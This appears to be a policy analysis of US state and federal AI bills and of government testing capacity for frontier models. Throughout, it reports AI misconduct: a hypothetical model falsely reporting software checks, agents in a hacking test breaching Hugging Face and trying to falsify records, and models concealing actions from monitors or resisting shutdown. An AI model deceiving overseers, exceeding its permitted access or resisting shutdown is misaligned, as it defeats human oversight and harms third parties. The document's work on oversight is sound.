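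Acting quickly doesn't require all of this discretion. Congress could let an agency change the threshold as models improved and still make it explain each restriction and defend it in court. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) also calls for a middle option. Michael promised on 4 November that the force would soon publish the laws that already apply to AI developers (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Such a list could show which powers the administration thinks it has, but developers would also need to know what conduct would lead officials to use them.

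### The invented case under the framework

The developer in the invented case has three weeks until release, so a full 30-day review would delay the release by at least nine days. The review would happen only if the NSA's director considered the model capable enough at hacking and the company agreed to take part. The reviewers might find the false reports about software checks, but the framework's known terms give them no reason to look for more or to hold back the model until the deception stopped.

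If the company had signed the accord, its monitoring should cover the deception, and its auditor and board committee should hear about it. The auditor and committee could recommend a delay, and the board could order one. If the board let the release go ahead, officials could ask the company to wait. They would need a ground such as hacking ability or foreign access to compel a delay, and the deception alone would not be enough. They would have a much stronger ground if the company's agents had broken into outside systems, as OpenAI's did in July.

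## 2024 to December 2026: American state laws and bills in Congress

Congress has never given officials the power to stop a model because it is dangerous or misaligned, so the Trump administration relied on export law in June 2026. The legislatures of California, in 2024, and New York, in 2025, came closer by passing bills that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In both states, the ban was dropped after the governor objected.

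### How the ban left state law

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and over $100 million to train. A developer could not have released such a model, or used it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The attorney general could have sued for penalties and asked a court for an injunction. Developers would not have needed official approval before release, but a judge could have kept a model off the market before it hurt anybody. The bill also required a yearly outside audit from 2026.

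Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. Companies that train models above the same computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and send it regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not ban releasing a dangerous model, and the legislature removed the outside audits required by an earlier draft.

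California's attorney general could therefore act against a developer only if it had hidden something, missed a report or broken its own framework. Breaking the framework could matter in a misalignment case, because a company that has promised to hold back models with certain faults breaks the law if it releases one anyway, though it can reduce that risk by promising less. SB 53 itself provides only for fines, but the attorney general might try to prevent the release under the state's general law against unlawful business practices.

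New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way between passage and signature. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or of doing $1 billion of damage. It would have let the attorney general seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, much less than in California.

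Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. On that description, an attorney general in any of the three states has a much stronger case against a company that conceals a fault than against one that discloses it and releases the model anyway.

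California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence in injury lawsuits. Developers could still have sold uncertified models, so the attorney general's main power would have been over the certifiers.

### What the federal bills would let officials do

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a computing threshold to take part before they sell a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Models would not have to pass the tests. The bill as introduced is meant to base later regulation on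 empirical testing, and the department would study dangers including loss of control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains the most detailed power to halt a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer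 or user.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would rest on a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it. A company that defied an order could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

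Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers versions that the developer makes by training the model further, and later models trained in substantial part on the model's outputs.

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. Such incidents include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down, concealing its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these requires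 injury or financial loss, so the bill addresses misalignment more directly than the others.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, with information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it or after modifying it substantially. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Gottheimer argues that private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

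In September, Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

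Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The harm threshold is almost the same as the FRONTIER Act's, and the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes the company as saying the government should be able to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

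The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would forbid the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up an agency to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of the bill's criteria for superintelligence: the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut it down. Current models can already do the first two to some extent, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how many criteria a model must meet and how well.

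| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Reach over internal use | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Model above a computing threshold | Energy Department runs the tests | Tests come before sale | Duty applies before market release | Loss of control is a subject of study |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | Yes, and over development | Loss of control counts if it could cause harm on the required scale |
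| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary | None | Weak, because it covers systems offered to others | Concealment and unintended goals count, but not in tests |
| American AI Security Act | Cyber or weapons capability | NSA, under Commerce Department rules | 30 days, plus 30 | Review comes before release | Not among the subjects of review |
| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | The government, subject to a court challenge | Not public | Reported terms concern release | Not public |
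| Anthropic's draft | Near-term risk of harm on the FRONTIER Act's scale | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not public | Covers use as well as release | Escape from control counts if it could cause harm on the required scale |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Model meets the definition of superintelligence | Congress, through the ban itself | Pause lasts until an agency exists | Yes, through the pause on development | Resisting shutdown is one criterion |

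### What outside audits would add

The FRONTIER Act would also require two kinds of audit. In one, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own safety framework. A company with a weak framework would pass this audit as long as it followed that framework.

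The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework was good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and its work would cover the developer's internal use of its models. It would report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Under the White House accord, by contrast, a company's auditor reports to the company's board.

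If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This would give officials evidence that UK AISI lacked in its investigation of Mythos 5, such as how the developer had trained the model. For a less urgent fault, the organisation could only recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to explain its plans, and the organisation would then give an opinion on whether they were enough. The bill provides fines for failing to reply but not for rejecting a recommendation, although the department could make some corrections compulsory by rule.

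The developer would pay the organisation that assessed its model. The bill tries to limit this conflict of interest through licensing conditions and a yearly report from the Government Accountability Office on the auditors' independence. It also protects licensed organisations from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take on the work, since a single claim could bankrupt a small firm, but it also means a careless organisation would risk little more than its licence.

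The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and once it had licensed the first organisation, developers could take another year to hire one. The emergency power does not depend on those rules, so the secretary might have to use it without the audits for the first year or two.

### Why the Hugging Face breach may not count

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's agents were found to be behind the Hugging Face breach, but the bill may not cover that breach. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* raises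 the same doubt.

Without that exclusion, the breach would probably qualify, because agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had not given them and some tried to falsify the records of what they had done. The homeland security secretary could argue that the attack was no longer part of the test once the agents reached the internet. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill does not define the phrase "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that everything the agents did was part of a structured test that had gone wrong.

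The rules on coverage create another problem. To be covered, a company must offer the technology to others, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the research prototype that carried out much of the attack. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular model, even a best-selling model would be exempt in its release year, because it had earned nothing the year before. A court might instead read the phrase to mean the company's AI systems in general, and the department could also change the definitions by rule.

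The exclusion has a sensible purpose, since developers need to provoke bad behaviour to find it and might test less if any laboratory failure could lead to a shutdown. Congress could protect tests and still cover escapes by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and affects nobody outside it.

### The invented case under three bills

The FRONTIER Act deals best with the developer's claim that retraining has made the old evidence irrelevant, because an order would bind the retrained model too. A provisional order could also be issued within the three weeks and last well beyond the planned release date, and it would apply to the staff who already use the model.

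The commerce secretary would still need a reason to expect a catastrophe. A model's false report of a software check shows that its reports are unreliable, but it falls short of showing that an incident with more than 50 victims is impending. The secretary's case would be much stronger if the model were also good at hacking or if the unchecked software ran a power grid. The developer might not even have to report the deception. The bill requires a report when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If staff saw the same behaviour during ordinary work, the developer would have to decide whether it showed such a risk.

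The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to covering this deception, because concealing an action from a monitoring mechanism is a covered incident in itself. But the developer and the institute both found the deception in tests, which do not count, and no customer has the model yet. If the deception recurred after release, the homeland security secretary could act on one clear instance, but only if the false report had misled a monitoring system and not just a user. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime.

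Under the American AI Security Act, a full review would take longer than the developer's three-week timetable, and with the extension it would delay the release by at least 39 days. The institute could use that time to test the retrained version, but the NSA would be looking for hacking and weapons skills. A model that was poor at both could deceive its supervisors and still finish the review with no recommendations against it. If the NSA ran out of time, the developer could release the model without any finding.

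### How high to set the threshold

Baker Botts points out that none of the incidents that the leading laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. Officials might still have been able to use the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, since both concern harm that has not happened yet, but the record suggests that the required finding would be hard to make. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the commerce secretary would have had to show that agents trying to pass a test were about to contribute to a disaster.

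*Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, objects that officials would learn about problems before they had the power to act on them. Losing control of a model would be a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, whereas California's SB 53 counts loss of control only when it causes death or injury. But officials could order a model stopped only if it posed a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. They could receive several reports that a model was evading its developer and have no power to stop it until they could identify a risk on that scale.

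The argument for a high threshold is that a secretary with a broader power could use it against a disfavoured company, as critics of the June export controls feared. The Kill Switch Act is more open to such abuse because one minor act of concealment would let the secretary intervene. Its main protection is that the response must be proportionate.

Congress could match the power to delay or stop a release more closely to the evidence. A credible finding of deception could justify a short, fixed delay for new tests, and only a risk of catastrophe could justify a longer halt. None of the proposals with published terms provides for such a short delay over misalignment. The American AI Security Act includes the delay but does not provide for deception testing.

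### A judge or an agency

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have ten days after a provisional order to ask the Commerce Department for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" but could choose the hearing officer. Except for constitutional claims, the developer could not go to court until the secretary issued a final order, roughly six weeks after the model went offline. Amodei has called a pause of about that length very substantial.

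Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to go to a judge before it could halt a model. A judge can act within days when a government lawyer shows real urgency, so this may add little delay. The greater difficulty is that the judge would have to weigh test results that specialists disagree about, some of them classified, and might refuse to halt the model because the science was unsettled. Under the FRONTIER Act, the court would decide only whether the secretary's decision was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or contrary to law, which leaves the technical judgement mostly with the department.

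That arrangement depends on the department judging honestly. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but could ignore the advice. The secretary would also have to give written reasons for an order, describe what the developer could do to end it, and send a copy to Congress within three days. These rules are stricter than those Howard Lutnick faced in June, when he gave Anthropic no explanation of the danger.

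The bill would also make its emergency power the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent another improvised shutdown, but officials might get around it by imposing an export control and saying their reason was the risk that foreigners would obtain the model, not the risk of catastrophe. A developer could sue, arguing that catastrophic risk was the real reason, and a court would have to decide what had motivated the officials.

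### Free speech and model weights

A developer that wanted to publish a model's weights could also argue that a mandatory review or a halt violated the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require the government's permission before someone speaks. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

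The closest precedents concern software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. Weights fit the second case better, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads, and the government would restrict them because of what a computer can do with them. But researchers study published weights, so a court could find that publishing them is a form of scientific communication.

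If the First Amendment did apply, the procedure for blocking a model would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove that a film was unprotected. Anthropic's draft comes closest to meeting this standard, because the government must persuade a judge before it can halt anything. The FRONTIER Act's six weeks without ordinary court review would be vulnerable, as would a 60-day NSA review that kept weights unpublished without a judge's involvement. The First Amendment objection is weaker when a model runs on the developer's own servers, because the company is selling a service and not publishing weights, although the model's answers may still be speech.

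### A floor or a ceiling for the states

The most active dispute in Congress is over whether federal law should override, or preempt, the state laws. As Obernolte and Trahan introduced it, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would displace existing duties.

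The sponsors want one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A developer releases the same model everywhere, so conflicting rules would add cost without making it safer. Opponents answer that states have acted while Congress has not. The sponsors' June draft would have overridden state rules for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, said that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported. The July bill is narrower, and Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, praised the change, according to Capitol Releases.

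The clause would rule out a state licence, because it covers any requirement that a developer obtain approval as a condition of release. It does not clearly rule out a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the one in SB 1047, because such a ban does not require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. A developer would certainly argue that the ban conflicted with the federal system. The bill's rule that only the commerce secretary may restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk binds federal officials, not states.

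Trahan has since moved towards the critics. Her outline of 19 November would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override only weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Such work happens mostly inside the company, where state law gives officials only periodic summaries. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

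### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. The new majorities take over in January, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses and must be reintroduced.

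Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act to pass before that. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House, on 18 November. At the end of the month, his bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. He is also drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave states free to go further.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026) and had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. Trahan had still not published the text of her revision a week after the outline. The American AI Security Act is before the Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Gottheimer has talked about passing a good bill through the House and finding partners in the Senate, which suggests this would happen in the next Congress.

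The text of the Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had not been published when reports of it appeared in September. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda and the Commerce Committee in January, and any successor bill will need Democratic leaders' support. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been pending for more than a year. Anthropic's draft is still a private proposal with no public sponsor. Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, now supports the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and his own plan would also forbid AI systems to design more capable successors. Wiener will enter the House in January with proposals for independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them.

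Trump has said he opposes any robust regulation of AI, and he could veto a bill that Congress passes. To override him, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the November count, up to 31 Republicans in the House. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act both have Republican sponsors, which makes them more likely to pass than a ban on superintelligence.

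States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships in January and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could sign up to receive incident and audit reports and sue over breaches of those duties, but they could not order a model's suspension. If Congress passes nothing, state legislatures could still revive the ban that California and New York gave up.

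## Staff, money and time for a review

A law that lets officials hold back a model is of little use if they cannot examine the model in time. Under the American AI Security Act, for example, a developer could release its model if the National Security Agency (NSA) missed its review deadline. Four public bodies now test frontier models or are responsible for reviewing them, and they differ greatly in size.

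| Body | Staff | Money | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About 100 | £66 million a year | From over 30 technical staff in May 2024 to more than 100 |
| CAISI | Perhaps 30 (estimate) | $10 million a year, or about $15 million with a loan | The same appropriation three years running |
| EU AI Office | More than 140, with 71 in the two main enforcement units | Part of the Commission's budget | Opened in 2024; about 40 more posts due in 2027 |
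| NSA's AI Security Center | Classified | Classified | Opened in 2023; the NSA has had a role in reviewing models since June 2026 |

### Who does the testing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most money of the bodies that publish a budget. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put its total government backing at £360 million. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. But its staff, apart from senior leaders, can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many gave up far larger salaries at AI companies to join.

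CAISI's budget is about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, apparently because it counted a loan from a federal technology fund as part of CAISI's budget. It also reported that UK AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has about 30 people. In April 2026, the White House removed a CAISI director four days into the job. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

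CAISI may get more money. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that the president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for it. The same request would cut the laboratory programmes of NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). A House bill would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Money alone will not solve the hiring problem. In its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, CAISI uses a fast-track hiring power for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates".

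The EU AI Office has fewer people to supervise AI than its headcount suggests, because many of its staff promote AI or coordinate policy. When it announced the office in May 2024, the Commission planned for more than 140 staff at the start, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office later reported only about 125, and reached 140 about two years after opening. Just over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people when enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

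The NSA has more hacking experience than the other three, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that expertise it will devote to reviews. Executive Order 14409 gave the agency new work but relies on existing appropriations, according to the Congressional Research Service. In late summer 2026 the agency's deputy director said it was still negotiating with developers for "access to all the models". He did not confirm that any company had yet provided an unreleased model, according to ExecutiveGov's article *Tim Kosiba*.

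### What they need from others

Any of these bodies can test a public model by downloading open weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, or by paying for access like any other customer. To test an unreleased model, it needs the developer's help and usually a second version without safeguards. UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, according to The New York Times. Britain's large stock of computing power helps less than its price suggests, because closed models run on their developers' machines. It is more useful for testing open models and running simulated networks.

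Security clearances are another constraint. NSA employees must hold them. CAISI can bring in evaluators from other agencies, and would need partners such as the Energy Department for tests involving nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. UK AISI recruits partly from the intelligence agencies and shares some of its findings only with them and with companies. The EU AI Office can appoint outside experts, but Christoph describes the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models as even smaller than the office's own staff.

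Low spending can also make a model look safer than it is. UK AISI warned in July that cheap tests may understate a model's hacking ability and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A small body with a fixed budget might therefore finish its review on time but underestimate the model's risk.

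### Review times and the pace of releases

Testers can show within hours that a safeguard fails, but they need much longer to work out why a model misbehaved. UK AISI published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and in May its testers got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But the institute took almost three months to publish its investigation of why Mythos 5 attacked a real software project.

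Transformer found that the developers' safety reports for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, since part of its work is classified.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader kept first place for about seven weeks. A 30-day review would last about 60% of that time, and a 60-day review would last longer than the median lead. The lead has kept changing since, and Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

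This comparison overstates what a developer loses by waiting when its rivals wait too, because a delay that applies to everyone leaves their order unchanged. Part of the review can also overlap with the developer's own final tests. But a developer does fall behind competitors the system doesn't cover. The American framework exempts open models, and Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released open models within about three weeks in April 2026, as R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* noted.

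### How many reviewers a queue needs

Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives the average number of models under review at once:

*L* = *λ* × *W*

Here *λ* is the number of models that arrive per day and *W* is the length of a review in days. If there are 20 covered releases a year, a 30-day review means 20 / 365 × 30 = 1.6 models under review on average, and a 60-day review means 3.3. Twenty a year is close to CAISI's recent workload. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about 23 a year counting from its first agreements in August 2024, though some covered models already on sale.

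Some weeks would be busier than the average. If releases came at random times, more than two models would be under review about 23% of the time, even with a 30-day window. Companies often release models in response to one another, which would make the busy periods worse.

The New York Times reported that four experts at UK AISI worked together to extract anthrax instructions from one chatbot. This estimate assumes that a normal team for one area of testing is four people, that a full review covers four areas (hacking, biological and chemical weapons, safeguards, and misalignment), and that nobody works on two models at once. Each review then occupies 16 people from start to finish.

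A testing centre also needs staff to build the tests. The Institute for Progress estimates that a fully equipped CAISI would spend $24.6 million a year on developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million on running evaluations and monitoring the field. From this ratio, we assume that a centre with a 30-day window needs 1.8 people building tests for every reviewer, and that a longer window needs no extra builders. The institute puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year.

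| | 30-day review | 60-day review |
|---|---|---|
| Models under review on average | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Reviewers | 26 | 53 |
| Reviewers and test builders | 73 | 100 |
| Staff cost a year | $26 million | $35 million |
| Staff cost per model | $1.3 million | $1.75 million |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the team size is based on one scene in a newspaper report. They leave out computing, contractors and any spare staff for busy weeks. Still, they suggest that CAISI, with perhaps 30 people, could staff 30-day reviews only by stopping almost all its other work, and could not staff 60-day reviews at all. UK AISI has about enough people for 60-day reviews, but only if they stop doing research.

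The Institute for Progress expects that once a centre has built its tests, they can run for many years without major changes. That seems optimistic for hacking tests, because GPT-6 Astra passed one soon after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed it, so a centre may have to keep most of its test builders.

### Evidence from drugs and aircraft

The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within ten months of accepting an application, or six months for priority drugs. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviews, and the FDA used the money to hire reviewers. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by Congress's auditors. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit an application with clinical data.

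The fees came with deadlines, which may have affected the quality of reviews. Daniel Carpenter, one of the two scholars who later examined whether drug approval could work for AI, reported with two colleagues in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to face safety problems later, including withdrawal from the market. FDA officials disputed some of the data. The association is a reason to be wary of judging an AI testing body by whether it finishes on time, though it does not prove that haste caused the problems.

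The FDA's approach to fees and hiring would probably work for AI too. Its ten-month timetable would not, because the median leader on Epoch's index stays ahead for only about a sixth of that time. A drug maker can wait because a patented drug can earn money for a decade or more. Drug reviewers also read evidence that a company has collected over several years of trials, whereas AI testers have to produce much of the evidence themselves during the review.

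The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) saves staff by letting manufacturers' employees do many of its checks. When the FAA certified the 737 MAX, Boeing had about 1,500 such employees, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. The certification took five years. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after a software system repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor.

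A House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. The FAA had enough time to find the fault, but Boeing did not tell the agency about the result, even though several Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew of it.

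AI developers likewise know far more about their models than any government tester, so some reliance on the developers' staff is hard to avoid. Delegation is more dangerous for misalignment than it was for aircraft, because the FAA could check Boeing's work against settled engineering standards, while officials have no comparable standard for checking what a developer's employees tell them about whether a model is deceptive.

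### What happens when the deadline passes

If the reviewers run out of time, the law must either let the model go ahead or keep it waiting. The American AI Security Act lets it go ahead. This protects developers from an agency that blocks models by doing nothing, and it gives officials a reason to start promptly.

A government could therefore also weaken the system just by underfunding it. On the assumptions above, a body with one team of 16 could complete about 12 reviews a year, at 30 days each. If 20 models arrived, at least eight would go on sale without a finished review or anyone having decided they were safe.

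Under a 1938 American law, a new drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected, although the agency could extend the period to 180 days. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. Congress ended automatic approval in 1962.

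Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the US market because the FDA's deadline ran only once the application was complete. An AI law could copy that rule, so that a developer would not benefit from a delay it caused by handing over the wrong version of its model or withholding its own test results. The law could also say that if officials miss the deadline, the developer may release the model only to known customers, a step officials could later reverse. This default should not extend to publishing the model's weights, because that could not be undone even if officials missed the deadline for lack of staff.

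### Ways to shorten the queue

Developers could give testers earlier versions of a model during training, so that testers could build their scenarios and measure dangerous capabilities before the formal window opened. This would shorten the delay without reducing the amount of work. Early results are a better guide to capabilities than to behaviour. A model that can break into a network will probably still be able to after a few more days of training, but that training can change how often it deceives people. In the invented case, the institute has already tested the original model, so it can spend most of its three weeks on the retrained one, but it cannot skip the second test.

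Accredited outside evaluators would add staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies' money because their contracts restrict outside work. This partly addresses Josh Gottheimer's doubts, reported by MeriTalk, about outside testers' capacity and clearances. The federation also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It concedes that another assessor would add time and cost. Private evaluators would also compete with governments for the same few specialists.

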